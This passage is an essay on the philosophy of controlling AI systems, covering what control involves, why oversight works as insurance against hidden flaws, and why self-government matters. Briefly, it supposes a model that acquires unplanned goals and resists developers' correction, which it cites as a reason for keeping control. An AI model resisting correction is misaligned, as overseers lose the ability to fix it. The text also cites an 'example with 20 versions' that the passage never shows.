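Philosophers who study control distinguish several parts of it: whether a thing follows a person's wishes, and whether the person can understand it, monitor it, intervene, and change or stop it. On that account, people who lose track of an aligned system lose much of their control over it, even though it still follows their wishes.

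More control is not always better. A self-driving car that instantly obeyed every order to stop could cause a crash on a motorway. Some kinds of control are also wrong in themselves. People admire self-control and see it as part of a person's dignity and independence, but they think badly of someone who wants complete control over another adult.

Controlling an AI system can resemble controlling oneself or controlling another person. If the system extends what a person or organisation does, controlling it is a kind of self-control, and a hospital that loses track of its own software has failed at something it should value. But wanting total control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person may be distasteful even if the robot has no mind, because of what the relationship represents. If such a robot ever were a moral person, controlling it would be wrong and leaving it uncontrolled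 might be unsafe, which is a good reason not to build one without a strong need.

Critics reply that people often have a lot of control over others without doing anything wrong, so a practice can't be condemned just for resembling such control. The argument also barely applies to the systems that banks and software companies use, which don't look like people. For those systems, it mostly supports keeping control.

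The practical reason for keeping control is insurance against an uncaught flaw. In the example with 20 versions, weaker oversight raises the chance of such a flaw from about 4% to 25%. If the flaw would cost a company $1 billion, better oversight is worth about $210 million on average, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. If the harm would be permanent, paying for better oversight later would not undo it.

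The ability to change a model's values is part of this insurance. Scott Alexander's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* points out that a dangerous future AI would probably acquire its goals as it was trained first to predict text, then to answer questions, then to work as an agent. Developers could easily end up with an unplanned mixture of goals, and they would need the model to let them correct it.

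If people could somehow prove that a system was aligned and would stay that way, insurance would matter less, but self-government would still matter. Most adults would not want a guardian to manage their lives, even one who made better decisions, because they want to make their own. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that even if life became no worse, humanity would lose something enormous if people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen.

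This gives people a reason to keep control, but not to keep it in the hands of whoever has it now. An AI company can control its models and still leave the public with very little control, which is Karpf's complaint about letting executives set the pace. People can also govern themselves without making every decision. A town can let an AI system run its buses and remain in charge, as long as it can take the job back. To do that, it needs someone who can still tell whether the buses are running well, and enough people who know how to run them.
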